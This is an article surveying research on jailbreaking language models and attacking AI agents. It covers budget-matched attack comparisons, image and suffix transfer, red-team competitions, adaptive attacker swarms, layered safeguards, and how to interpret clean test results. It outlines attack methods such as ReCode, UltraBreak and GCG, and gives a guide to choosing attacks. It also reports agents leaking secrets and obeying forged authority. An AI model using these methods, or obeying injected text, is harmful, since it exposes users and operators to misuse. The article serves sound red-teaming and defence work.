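Most published comparisons let each attack use its own budget. *Fair ASR* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) instead gave 11 black-box attacks the same number of calls to the target model. It measures budget in calls because every black-box attack needs them, testers can count them even on closed models, and providers limit them. An attacker who sends hundreds of harmful requests may also lose their account.

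The August 2026 study used 200 HarmBench requests, five target models and up to 100 calls per request. The ranking of attacks changed with the number of calls allowed. On Llama 3.1 8B, TAP succeeded on 60.5% of requests within five calls and best-of-N on 43.5%. Within 100 calls, best-of-N succeeded on 96.0% and TAP on 91.5%.

| Attack | Method | Average ASR within 100 calls | Average calls used |
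|---|---|---|---|
| ReNeLLM | a model rewrites the request and places it in a scenario | 98.7% | 3.9 |
| CodeAttack | eight fixed templates that present the request as code | 90.7% | at most 8 |
| CipherChat | five fixed encodings | 88.5% | at most 5 |
| Best-of-N | random changes to the text | 81.3% | 42.5 |
| TAP | tree search with an attacker model | 70.3% | 40.3 |
| PAIR | repeated rewriting by an attacker model | 60.8% | 47.8 |

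Simple templates did better than most of the elaborate searches. One reason may be that the attacker model was weak. He and colleagues used Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, for every attack that needed a model to write it. *Capability-Based Scaling Laws for LLM Red-Teaming* (2025) tested more than 500 pairs of attacker and target, and found that more capable models are better attackers and that success drops sharply once the target is more capable than the attacker. With a stronger attacker model, PAIR and TAP might have done better than the templates.

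Templates also did much worse on newer closed models. He and colleagues ran a second test with 100 requests, up to 20 calls and a stricter judge:

| Attack | GPT-5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeAttack | 33% | 11% | 11% |
| Best-of-N | 7% | 2% | 12% |
| TAP | 50% | 12% | 43% |
| ReNeLLM | 31% | 54% | 21% |
| ReCode | 85% | 80% | 46% |

The new judge and requests explain only a little of the drop in CodeAttack's success rate. Two open models appeared in both tests, and its success rate on them fell from 89.5% to 86% and from 83.5% to 76%. The closed models therefore seem much better at resisting these published templates.

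No older attack was best on all three closed models. ReNeLLM did best on Gemini, while TAP did best on GPT-5 and Claude. He et al. designed ReCode after seeing the first set of results. It has a model rewrite the request once in milder words, then randomly changes characters and puts the result in a code template. On Claude, ReCode's success rate rose from 46% to 57% without the code template, possibly because Claude recognised that kind of template as a jailbreak.

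Counting calls to the target leaves out other work an attack requires. In the second test, TAP called its attacker model about 50 times per request on average, ReCode seven times and CodeAttack not at all. But someone had to write CodeAttack's templates, and He and colleagues did not count that work. They also tested only single messages, so the results don't cover attacks over several turns.

### Equal amounts of computing

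Black-box tests can't include GCG, which needs the weights. To compare it with attacks in ordinary language, Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Under Pressure*, counted the arithmetic operations that each attack used. They estimated the cost of running a model once as

2 × N × L

where N is the number of weights and L is the number of tokens. In their version of GCG, each step tests 128 swaps and computes one gradient, which they counted as another three runs. For a model with 7 billion weights and a text of 100 tokens, a step takes 131 × 2 × 7 billion × 100 operations, or about 183 trillion.

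On Qwen2.5-7B, GCG needed an average of 400 trillion operations per request to reach a 50% success rate. PAIR needed 39 trillion, and randomly chosen templates from *Jailbroken* needed 23 trillion. After ten steps, GCG had succeeded on 73% of requests, PAIR on 97% and the templates on 94%.

These results are good evidence that templates need less compute than GCG to attack this model. They are weaker evidence about what GCG can achieve, because 400 trillion operations cover only two or three steps. Zou and colleagues ran GCG for 500 steps and tested four times as many swaps in each. A longer run would use even more compute, but it might also succeed on requests where the templates fail. Developers who want to know whether any attack can get through need that longer run, while someone estimating how little compute a criminal would need to misuse the model can start with the templates.

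Ehghaghi and colleagues also concluded that larger models resist GCG better, since reaching a 50% success rate took 20 times as much compute on the 7-billion-weight version of Qwen2.5 as on the 0.5-billion-weight version. Most of that increase comes from the larger model having 14 times as many weights, which makes each GCG step take about 14 times as much compute even if the model is no harder to break. Success after ten steps fell from 99% on the smaller model to 73% on the larger one, which is better evidence of greater resistance.

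Safety training can change which attacks work. Qwen3-4B-SafeRL is a version of Qwen3-4B with extra training against harmful requests in ordinary language:

| Attack, ten steps | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-4B-SafeRL |
|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 98% | 75% |
| Templates | 86% | 83% |
| GCG | 36% | 67% |

The training made PAIR less successful and GCG more successful. Ehghaghi and colleagues suggest that GCG's strange token sequences were unlike anything in the training. In contrast, R2D2's training stopped GCG but left the model open to readable prompts. A developer who tests only the kind of attack used in training could therefore miss a weakness that the training created or left in place.

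Other comparisons also found ordinary-language attacks more efficient. *Systematic Scaling Analysis of Jailbreak Attacks in Large Language Models* (Wang, Balashankar and Chandrasekaran, 2026) compared four types of attack and found that prompt-based methods used computing more efficiently than optimisation. For all four, success rose with computing and then levelled off. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) reports that PAIR took an average of 34 seconds and about three cents to find a jailbreak for Vicuna, while GCG's default settings needed 1.8 hours on a graphics processor with 72 GB of memory. Some gradient attacks are faster than GCG, including the version of PGD that works on mixtures of tokens.

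Comparing attacks at an equal budget is not fully fair if one attack may use text that a simple filter would block. GCG's suffixes are usually gibberish, and a filter can detect them by their high perplexity, a measure of how unlikely a text is. *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (2024) therefore sets the same perplexity limit for five attacks and counts the arithmetic operations each one uses. It calculates perplexity from how often short runs of words occur, so the limit doesn't depend on any particular language model. The attacks are adapted to this limit, which is fairer than running GCG unchanged and letting the filter block it.

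### Do images transfer between models?

The first large study of whether image jailbreaks transfer between models found almost no transfer. Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024), in *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, tested more than 40 open models that read both images and text. Images optimised on one model, or on eight at once, always jailbroke those models but had little or no effect on others, even those with the same image encoder or the same underlying language model.

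Schaeffer and colleagues then tested whether an image optimised on one model would also work on closely related models, which had the same starting weights and overlapping training data. On those models, the image raised a score for how harmful and useful the answers were from about 15% to between 40% and 60%, compared with 87.5% on the original model. The effect was weaker after further training. An image optimised on a model after one pass through its training data raised the score only from about 30% to 40% when tested on that model after three passes. Optimising an image on eight closely related models at once brought the score on most targets close to the maximum.

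Few attackers have eight models closely related to a closed model. A company that lightly retrains a public model may be more exposed, because an attacker could make similar versions from the same public model.

*Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models* (Cui, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that an attack called UltraBreak transfers much better between models. It optimises one image on a single open model, Qwen2-VL-7B, and uses that image for every request. Three changes help the image work on other models: UltraBreak randomly shifts, rotates and resizes the image during optimisation, penalises sharp differences between neighbouring pixels, and rewards replies for having roughly the right meaning instead of matching exact words. The resulting images contain shapes that look like letters, which many models have learned to read.

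| Requests | Target models | No attack | UltraBreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeBench | five open models | 40.6% | 71.1% |
| AdvBench | five open models | 6.0% | 52.2% |
| MM-SafetyBench | five open models | 35.1% | 58.5% |
| Mixed set | GPT-4.1-nano, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, Claude 3 Haiku | 20.0% | 32.3% |

Some of these models often answer harmful requests without any attack, so the gain over that baseline is a better measure of an attack's strength than its raw success rate. UltraBreak's 71.1% on SafeBench is about 30 percentage points above the rate without an attack. On the three commercial models, all small versions, the gain was 12 points.

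The image also comes with text that tells the model how to begin its answer. In a test on four of the open models, the text alone succeeded on 25.5% of AdvBench requests and the full attack on 57.6%. Nearly all the successes with text alone came from one weak model, so the image helped on the others. The main comparison for the commercial models is between the full attack and no attack, so the text may account for some of the 12-point gain.

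UltraBreak does not contradict Schaeffer and colleagues, who never claimed that transfer was impossible. They optimised the pixels to produce particular replies, without UltraBreak's constraints. When Cui and colleagues removed those constraints, the image's success rate on the source model for SafeBench requests rose from 81.6% to 89.8%, but its average success rate on the other models fell from 71.8% to 52.0%.

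Gradients may not be necessary. FigStep, an older attack that puts part of the request in the picture as readable text, averaged 66.5% on SafeBench across the same five open models. It needs a new picture for each request, while UltraBreak reuses one.

None of this helps a seller much, because UltraBreak creates a whole image from random pixels and does not constrain it to look like a product photo. WebMirage kept its changes small, but it needed the weights of the agent's own model.

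### Do text suffixes transfer?

Zou and colleagues found in 2023 that GCG suffixes could work on closed models, but later results have been uneven. Andriushchenko and colleagues used random search to find a suffix on GPT-4, then tried it with their template on Claude models:

| Target | ASR |
|---|---|
| Claude 2.0 | 100% |
| Claude 2.1 | 0% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 98% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 100% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0% |
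| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 96% |

Models from the same company, some released together, ranged from completely vulnerable to completely resistant. The template and repeated attempts may account for many of the successes, so the figures don't isolate the effect of the suffix. All six models are now old, but the spread is a reason not to assume that one model's results apply to others from the same company.

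Ehghaghi and colleagues optimised GCG suffixes on a very small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, and tried them on Qwen3-8B, where they succeeded on 15% of requests. The success rate rose over the first few steps and then levelled off, so more steps of the same kind probably wouldn't have helped. The paper's description of its methods names a different source model, Tulu3-8B, so it is uncertain which source model was used.

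Trying a transferred suffix takes little effort, and one success proves that the target has a weakness. A failure is only weak evidence that the target is robust, because a suffix optimised on a more closely related model, or a readable prompt, may still work.

### Choosing an attack

Testers should start with the access and budget of the attacker they are worried about, then give the attack more help than that attacker would have. Nasr and colleagues recommend telling human testers about every defence in the system, since real attackers may eventually discover those defences. Testers should also try several different attacks rather than run one for a long time, because the best attack changed from model to model in nearly every comparison.

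| Access | Input | Start with | Then try |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | image with a limit on pixel changes | PGD with random restarts, run through the agent's resizing and parser | a search without gradients, in case the gradients are masked |
| Weights | text | templates and a strong attacker model | GCG or PGD, using a judge's score as the objective, on requests that still fail |
| Token probabilities | text | a template adapted to the model | random search for a suffix |
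| Text replies, up to about 20 calls | user's text | fixed templates and encodings | rewriting by a strong attacker model |
| Text replies, hundreds of calls | user's text | tree search and best-of-N | people, with conversations of several turns |
| Text replies and visible tool calls | text on a web page | several runs of an evolutionary search | people who know the defence |
| Text replies | image | readable text in the image | images optimised on open models close to the target, with random shifts and resizing |

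## How well do current agents resist attack?

In the two largest public competitions, people broke every agent they attacked, though some agents failed far more often than others. The best models of late 2026 resist almost all attacks from earlier competitions, but they do much worse against a capable attacker that can keep adjusting its attack.

### Public competitions

Gray Swan, a company that tests the security of AI systems, ran the larger of the two competitions in March and April 2025. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports that almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts, competing for $171,800 in prizes. They attacked agents built on 22 models in 44 scenarios with simulated tools. In one scenario, the attacker had to make a shopping agent buy a gun even though the agent had information that its user was 14. An automated judge evaluated each submission,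 and experts from the UK and US government institutes decided appeals.

Participants succeeded more than 62,000 times, in about 3.4% of attempts. The paper also gives success rates per session, which are higher:

| Attacker's aim | Attack typed by the user | Attack hidden in material the agent reads |
|---|---|---|
| Leak private information | 7.8% | 29.8% |
| Produce prohibited content | 4.8% | 15.9% |
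| Take a prohibited action | 4.2% | 36.8% |
| All aims | 5.7% | 27.1% |

Prompt injections worked better than direct attacks for every goal that participants tried to achieve with both. This fits Chu's observation that most agents trust material from their environment too much. The comparison isn't controlled, because participants chose which attack to try on which agent.

Gray Swan then selected 4,700 of the successful attacks and replayed them on 19 models, including some that had not been in the competition. A single attack produced the forbidden behaviour in 20% to 60% of cases, depending on the model, and ten attacks raised that to nearly 100% on most models. All these attacks had already worked on at least one model, so the figures apply to an attacker who starts with a good collection of proven attacks.

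*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a later, smaller competition limited to prompt injections, in which 464 people made 271,588 attempts against 13 models. An attack counted as a success only if the agent took the harmful action and its final reply gave the user no sign of it. For example, an injection in a marketing email might make an agent mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of its summary. Participants succeeded 8,648 times, with success rates ranging from 0.5% of attempts on Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% on Gemini 2.5 Pro.

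Those percentages look small because they count every attempt, including early drafts and bad ideas. Participants still found at least one working attack on Claude Opus 4.5 in 13 of 37 scenarios, and on Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37. Successes also rose roughly in line with attempts throughout the competition, so participants had not run out of working attacks when it ended.

Participants could see the whole conversation before the injection and knew exactly which tool call they needed, unlike a stranger planting text on a web page. This made attacks easier, but participants could inject only one piece of text and could not follow up after the agent responded. Most of the models ran with their reasoning switched off.

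The rates from the two competitions can't show whether agents improved, because the second required concealment, allowed no direct attacks, and used different scenarios and models. Gray Swan has continued to run the injection competition, most recently in August 2026, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). The report also describes a new three-week bounty in which people attack production agents, meaning the complete software that customers use.

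### Attackers that learn from each failure

In April 2025, Zhan, Fang and colleagues broke all eight defences they tested in *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*, with attack success rates consistently above 50%. Later that year, Nasr and colleagues broke all 12 defences they tested. Both papers tested defences added to a model, so neither shows how well newer models resist attacks on their own.

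*Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, 2026) tested how well three models (Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) resist attack. Each model served as both attacker and target in 21 scenarios, with five contests for every combination of attacker, target and scenario, or 945 in total. The attacker had up to 15 rounds per contest and could change its approach after seeing each response, while the target had no memory of earlier rounds.

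| Target | Success in round 1 | Success within 15 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.0% | 7.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.0% | 9.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.0% | 16.8% |

The table uses figures from Jain and colleagues' revised paper. They reported slightly higher 15-round figures, 8.3% to 19.0%, in their abstract for the ICML machine-learning conference.

The difference between one round and 15 is partly due to the experiment's design. Jain and colleagues revised the scenarios during development so that successful attacks could emerge over several rounds, and a different set might have produced more successes in round 1. A control experiment gives better evidence that learning matters. On three scenarios, an attacker that could see its earlier attempts won 13 of 36 contests, while an attacker with the same 15 attempts but no record of them won none.

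In another experiment on three scenarios, attacks succeeded in 57.4% of contests when the target did not remember earlier rounds and 31.5% when it did. A page author normally has the easier case of a target without memory, since each visitor's agent reads the page without knowing about the author's earlier tests.

Claude and Gemini had opposite weaknesses that are not visible in the averages. In a larger follow-up with 60 contests per model, Claude Opus 4.6 revealed a protected password in 30, GPT-5.4 in six and Gemini in three. In one case Claude refused to give the password, then included it while explaining how to encode a connection address. Gemini was more vulnerable to false authority, accepting a forged change to a reviewer's score, hidden in an author's reply to the reviews, in 26 of 60 contests. GPT-5.4 accepted the change once and Claude never did. In a further test, telling the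 targets to prioritize the original task over later additions that contradicted it cut forged-score failures from 13 of 45 to none, but password failures stayed at 18 of 45.

These agents had no working tools. A program checked their written output for a forbidden password, decision or simulated action, so a real agent's parser might have rejected some of the outputs counted as successful attacks.

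### A swarm of attackers

In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (November 2026), Kurakin, Karande and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested newer models with a stronger attacker, a swarm of 16 agents in eight teams. Each agent wrote injections, tried them on the target, and saw how close they came to working. The agents shared notes and could look up the best attempts so far. Each had 20 attempts at each of 100 scenarios, or 320 per scenario for the whole swarm.

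The attacker's goal was always a harmless action unrelated to the user's request. In one scenario, a user asks an agent to book a tutor, and the injection has to make it record a particular blood pressure reading. Kurakin and colleagues chose harmless goals to test whether a model ignores instructions from outsiders, since a model might refuse a malicious goal simply because it recognises the harm. To succeed, the attacker had to make the model call the right tool with almost exactly the right details. The table shows the share of scenarios in which the swarm succeeded when Gemini 4 Argon controlled the attacking agents:

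| Target | Within 150 attempts | Within 320 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 13% | 34% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 66% | 90% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 69% | 94% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 97% | 99% |
| Kimi K3 | 95% | 99% |
| GLM-5.3 | 99% | 99% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 99% | 99% |

The last three are recent open-weight models that score well on tests of general ability. Kurakin and colleagues note that recent Gemini models and some Claude models fail on less than 1% of attacks replayed from Gray Swan's competitions. Nasr and colleagues found a similar gap between static and adaptive attacks, although the two tests here also had different goals and counted success differently.

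The attacker's strength made a large difference. When any of the three Flash models controlled the swarm, the swarm succeeded against Gemini 4 Argon in at most 1% of scenarios within 150 attempts. Argon did better as an attacker, partly because it was better at making the unwanted tool call look like a necessary step in the user's task. Its agents also converged on promising ideas faster.

The goals were harmless, so the results probably overstate how often the same swarm could get an agent to do something obviously malicious. Kurakin and colleagues respond that an attacker could build a harmful sequence from innocent-looking steps, such as listing files, encrypting them and deleting the originals, but they did not test this.

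### Developers' own figures

Developers publish test results in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. VentureBeat summarises the prompt-injection results in Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026:

| Setting | Attempts | No added safeguards | With safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 200 | 0% | |
| Operating a graphical interface, with extended thinking | 1 | 17.8% | |
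| Operating a graphical interface, with extended thinking | 200 | 78.6% | 57.1% |

The same model could therefore look completely secure or highly vulnerable, depending on the task and the number of attempts. The coding environment was described as constrained, so the 0% result doesn't apply to every coding agent.

Anthropic's June 2026 card covers Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which are one model with different safeguards. Citing the card, the consultancy Digital Applied (2026) reports that adaptive injections in coding tasks succeeded 0.41% of the time, compared with 2.09% for Claude Opus 4.8. The test allowed 200 attempts per scenario. Anthropic states that Mythos 5 had the best result yet on a Gray Swan injection benchmark, but describes its overall resistance as broadly comparable to that of the previous two models. The 2.09% for Opus 4.8 is higher than the 0% for the older Opus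 4.6, but the two cards may have used different attacks or scenarios.

OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its tests of jailbreaks for hacking assistance, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. These figures cover only the model's own refusals, not the separate filters OpenAI adds around it.

Specialists still got past the whole system for GPT-5.6 before launch. According to Penligent, a security vendor that summarised OpenAI's system card, the UK AI Security Institute found universal jailbreaks for hacking, which work for many different requests, in every round of pre-launch testing. Some took only hours to develop. The jailbreaks kept working through long tasks with tools, and they did not seem to make the model worse at hacking. OpenAI reproduced and blocked the attacks that the institute reported, but the institute expected further testing to find similar ones.

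### Expert hours

When skilled testers eventually succeed against every system, the attack success rate (ASR) is 100% for all of them, but the time testers need can still show which systems are stronger. In his talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Xander Davies of the UK AI Security Institute said that the team took about five hours to jailbreak one model for a narrow category of biological misuse, and about ten minutes for other kinds of harmful request to the same model.

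Davies attributed the 30-fold difference to companies' deliberate investment in protecting a few dangerous areas. A model can therefore have a strong safeguard against biological misuse and still produce abusive text within minutes of its release. Both times come from the same model and team, so comparing them is more informative than either number alone.

Hours are hard to compare between exercises because they depend on the testers' skill, tools, access and earlier experience with similar systems. When the institute tested OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse, OpenAI gave it prototypes of the safeguards, versions of the model with some protections removed, and the internal policy on what to block. Testers could also read the reasoning of the models that monitored the conversations, and OpenAI switched off some protections so that testers could attack the others separately. An outsider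 with the same skills but without this access would probably have needed longer.

Expert time also measures only the effort of finding an attack. If it takes five hours to find a universal jailbreak and someone posts it online, the next person may need five minutes to use it. Automated attackers complicate the measure further, because a swarm of them can make hundreds of attempts without an expert present.

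### Safeguards around the model

Companies don't rely only on the model to resist. They surround it with other safeguards, which act at different points in the agent loop.

**Input and output classifiers** are separate models that look for attacks or harmful content. An input classifier checks material before the main model uses it. Google's *How Gemini Apps help protect users from malicious content & prompt injection* says that when Gemini detects something suspicious, it may warn the user, leave out the suspicious part, or decline to answer. An output classifier checks the main model's response. OpenAI has also added classifiers that examine the model's activations for signs of hacking misuse.

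A classifier can redirect a request instead of blocking it. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes safeguards that passed flagged requests from Fable 5 to a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8. The safeguards acted in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, but sometimes flagged harmless requests.

**Tool permissions** limit what the agent can do even after an attack has fooled the model. If the shopping agent can send email only to addresses its user has saved, a page author can't make it forward receipts to a stranger. This limit also stops the agent from emailing a new shop when the user asks it to. It doesn't prevent harm from permitted actions, such as buying the wrong kettle.

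Confirmation steps pause the agent before a payment, deletion or other consequential action. They help against concealed attacks because the user sees the action before it happens instead of relying on the agent's summary afterwards. But the user has to notice what is wrong, and people may start approving actions without checking them if the agent asks too often.

**Account monitoring** looks for patterns across many requests. OpenAI analyses conversations after they happen and applies stricter rules to accounts it considers higher risk. This could interrupt someone who needs hundreds of tries to find a jailbreak. Monitoring is less suited to prompt injection, because the attacker can test on private accounts and the victim's account has done nothing suspicious.

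The competitions and automated attacks described above mostly tested models without these outer safeguards, so a complete product may resist attacks better than the model alone. Companies don't present the safeguards as a permanent fix. In *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, Gavish (2026) of Google's security team writes that indirect injection isn't a problem a company can solve once and then stop working on.

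### What combined defences cost

More filters usually catch more attacks, but they can also block more legitimate requests, slow the system down and use more memory. Luo and Han (2026) measured these trade-offs in *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, using 19 attacks and 15 defences. They considered defences at three stages: classifiers that check the request, methods that rewrite the request or add a safety reminder, and classifiers that check the response. They first picked five representative attacks, then found the combinations of defences that blocked the most attacks while preserving the quality of ordinary answers.

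No single defence was best for every purpose. WildGuard, an open classifier, reduced attack success by 79.9% when it checked requests alone. Adding PromptGuard, a much smaller classifier, raised the reduction to 86.7%. Luo and Han recommended that pair for systems with little memory, and two larger combinations for other uses. They then tried all three on two newer models with 200 harmful requests from HarmBench:

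| Combination | Fewer attack successes, GPT-5.4-mini | Fewer attack successes, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Harmless requests refused | Added delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two request classifiers | 90.4% | 84.8% | 1.2% on both | none |
| Two request and two response classifiers | 92.3% | 96.1% | 8.0% and 7.2% | 0.48 s |
| Two request classifiers, a rewriting step and three response classifiers | 100.0% | 96.3% | 7.6% and 8.0% | 2.16 s |

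Luo and Han measured the delays on a different model, Llama 3 8B. The refusals come from 250 harmless prompts written to resemble harmful ones, such as a question about a fictional character's credit card. Neither model refused any of them without the added defences. The largest combination of defences led to about 20 refusals, and the smallest led to three. Ordinary users rarely ask such questions, so they would probably see a lower refusal rate, but someone working in medicine or security might see more refusals.

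The figures for blocked attacks are relative reductions, averaged over the five attacks. A drop in ASR from 80% to 8% and a drop from 10% to 1% both count as a 90% reduction, although the first attack still succeeds eight times as often as the second. The table therefore doesn't give the share of attacks that got through.

A bigger limitation is that Luo and Han chose the attacks that worked best on undefended models, which they acknowledge could miss attacks aimed at a particular defence. All three recommended combinations include PromptGuard, one of the filters that Nasr and colleagues had defeated with an adaptive search. An attacker would also have to get past the other classifiers, but the study doesn't establish how much harder that would be.

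The tests also covered only harmful requests made by the user in a single message, without agents, tools or prompt injections. Luo and Han left out the most advanced closed models because the attacks almost never worked on them in trial runs, even without added defences. They also worried that providers might tighten the filters on an account that kept breaking the rules, which would change the system during the test.

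### Better models or better filters?

There is good evidence that some developers' models have become more resistant, apart from any improvement in filters. The clearest comes from Kurakin and colleagues, who switched off all of Google's external defences. Against the same swarm with 150 attempts, Gemini 3.6 Flash resisted in 3% of scenarios, 3.7 Flash in 31% and 3.8 Flash in 34%. Some of the gain may reflect the swarm's starting strategies, which the researchers had collected by attacking an older version of Gemini. Gemini 4 Argon resisted in 87%, but it belongs to a different product line from the Flash models, so its lead isn't due only to its being a newer generation.

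Dziemian and colleagues found a similar improvement when they replayed 2,679 successful attacks from their competition. The attacks worked 45% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% on Gemini 3 Pro. This comparison favours the newer model because participants had developed some of the attacks against Gemini 2.5 Pro and none against Gemini 3 Pro.

General capability doesn't explain the gains well. Among the 13 models in that competition, scores on a difficult science test had only a weak and statistically insignificant relationship with resistance to attack. Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, which are newer than many of the models in these studies, failed nearly every time against the swarm. Davies likewise credited the progress on jailbreaks to effort and investment rather than more capable models.

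Training a model to resist attacks can also make it refuse more legitimate requests. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 resists prompt injection better than Sonnet 4.6 and refuses malicious coding requests much more reliably, but also refuses more legitimate ones. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra handles unsafe requests better than GPT-5.6 Sol while refusing fewer harmless ones, so this tradeoff isn't inevitable.

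Fewer results isolate the effect of filters on agents. The best example is a test of Claude Opus 4.6 operating a graphical interface, where safeguards reduced the attack success rate after 200 attempts from 78.6% to 57.1%. Kurakin and colleagues also attacked Gemini 3.6 Flash with Google's external defences switched on, and succeeded in only 6 of 80 AgentDojo scenarios. However, they used a weaker attacker, malicious goals and just 25 attempts, so the difference from the 99% success rate without filters can't be attributed to the filters alone.

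Anthropic's current models would allow a cleaner test for misuse in hacking and biology. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) describes the two as the same underlying model, with strong safeguards in those areas on Fable. If testers ran the same adaptive jailbreaks on both, any difference in results in those areas would come mainly from the safeguards.

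## What does an exercise show when no attack succeeds?

When Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.6 in a constrained coding environment, no prompt injection worked, even with 200 attempts. A null result like this may mean that the agent resists attack very well, or that the test was too small or the attackers too weak to find a failure that exists. Simple probability is enough to calculate how large a test has to be, but judging the attackers' strength takes other evidence.

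### The rule of three

Suppose an agent fails on a fraction p of all prompts of some kind, and testers try n of them at random. The chance that every attack fails is

(1 − p)^n

To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean result, set this chance to 5% and solve for p:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

This approximation is called the rule of three, and it works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. AdvBench, a widely used collection of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. If a model refuses them all, the upper bound on its failure rate is 0.57%, or about one prompt in 174. If the true rate were any higher, fewer than one in 20 such tests would find no failures. The bound assumes that the judge catches every failure. If the judge misses half of them, the bound doubles.

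A model can pass this test and still fail fairly often. If it fails on 1 prompt in 1,000, it has a 59% chance of passing all 520, because 0.999^520 is 0.59. At 1 failure in 10,000, the chance is 95%. Rates this low matter for widely used systems. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) cites a figure of 2.5 billion messages a day for ChatGPT. At that volume, a failure rate of one in a million messages would mean about 2,500 failures a day, and testers would need about three million trials without a failure to rule out a higher rate.

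### How much should a clean result change anyone's mind?

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how far a clean result should shift belief between two hypotheses. One is that the failure rate is some unacceptable p, and the other is that it is only half of p. The likelihood ratio compares the chance of a clean result under each:

Λ = [(1 − p) / (1 − p/2)]^n

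The new odds of the higher rate are the earlier odds multiplied by Λ. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, and a ratio of 0.1 divides them by ten. With 520 clean prompts and p = 0.1%, Λ is 0.77, so someone who initially gave the higher rate a 50% chance should still give it a 44% chance.

Kaur works at the research laboratory of a security company, APIsec, but the argument uses only elementary probability. The figures below follow directly from the formulas above. They give the number of clean, independent prompts that a tester needs for each claim:

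| Claim | p = 1% | p = 0.1% | p = 0.01% | p = 0.001% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Odds of the higher rate fall by half | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 | 138,629 |
| A model with failure rate p would pass less than 5% of the time | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 | 299,572 |
| Odds fall tenfold | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 460,514 |
| Odds fall a hundredfold | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 | 921,028 |

How far the odds should fall depends on the stakes. If releasing an unsafe model would be 100 times as bad as needlessly delaying a safe one, and the odds start even, Kaur's rule requires a hundredfold fall. Testers need 915 prompts for this at a failure rate of 1%, and about 92,000 at 0.01%.

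Kaur assumes that a tester could feasibly run at most 100,000 independent prompts. Under that limit, a clean result can't halve the odds of p against p/2 if p is below about 1.4 in 100,000, and Kaur concludes that developers need other kinds of evidence for such rare failures. Running a million prompts would lower this threshold tenfold, while requiring a tenfold fall in the odds would raise it to 4.6 in 100,000. Comparing p with zero instead of p/2 would only halve the number of prompts needed.

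Kaur claims that with 520 prompts and p = 1%, a clean result carries 1.4 times as much evidence as a single failure. The arithmetic is right, but both results favour the lower rate of 0.5% over 1%, because one failure is fewer than the 5.2 expected at 1% or the 2.6 expected at 0.5%. As Kaur acknowledges, a single failure favours the higher rate only when p is small enough, which here means below about 0.27%. One confirmed failure still proves that the model can fail, whatever the rate.

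Kaur also compared the table's requirements with the sizes of eight public test collections, which range from 250 to 2,100 prompts. Seven of the eight are large enough to keep the chance of a false pass below 5% at a failure rate of 1%, but none is large enough at 0.1%. Kaur's summary that current collections support every claim at 1% is too generous, since AdvBench has 520 prompts and HarmBench has 400, well short of the 915 needed.

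Comparing two models takes more prompts than testing one. Testers need about 3,700 prompts per model to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in the failure rate from 1% to 0.5%. Testers using AdvBench would detect that drop 22.6% of the time.

This audit used only assumed failure rates and the size of each collection, so it doesn't measure the collections' quality. The collections also measure different things. XSTest, for example, contains 250 harmless prompts for detecting needless refusals.

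### What counts as one trial?

The formulas assume that trials are independent, but test collections often contain many versions of the same template. A model that refuses one version will probably refuse the others. Statisticians correct for this with an effective sample size:

effective n = n / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

Here m is the number of prompts in each family of near-duplicates, and ρ measures how closely results within a family agree, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). If 520 prompts come in families of ten and ρ is 0.1, the effective sample size is 274 and the upper bound on the failure rate rises from 0.57% to 1.1%. If ρ is 1, the effective sample size is only 52 and the bound is 5.6%. Kaur warns that using the effective size in the rule of three is only an approximation, and recommends also reporting a bound from a statistical model that includes the correlation.

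Collecting several answers to each prompt creates a similar problem. Anthropic's 2023 report on Claude 2 described a test that collected five answers to each of 328 prompts. Four prompts produced at least one answer that the judge rated as more harmful than a standard refusal. This gives a 95% range of 0.33% to 3.09% for the share of prompts that can cause a failure. It doesn't give the share of answers that were harmful, because the four prompts could have produced between four and 20 harmful answers out of 1,640.

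An adaptive campaign is a more extreme case. Suppose an expert sends an agent 100 prompts and uses each reply to write the next one. The prompts aren't independent, and all 100 may fail because the expert started from a mistaken idea. Kaur therefore counts the whole campaign as one trial. A second trial has to start over with a different tester or random seed and no shared notes. By this standard, the Google DeepMind swarm whose 16 agents shared notes over 320 attempts completed one trial per scenario.

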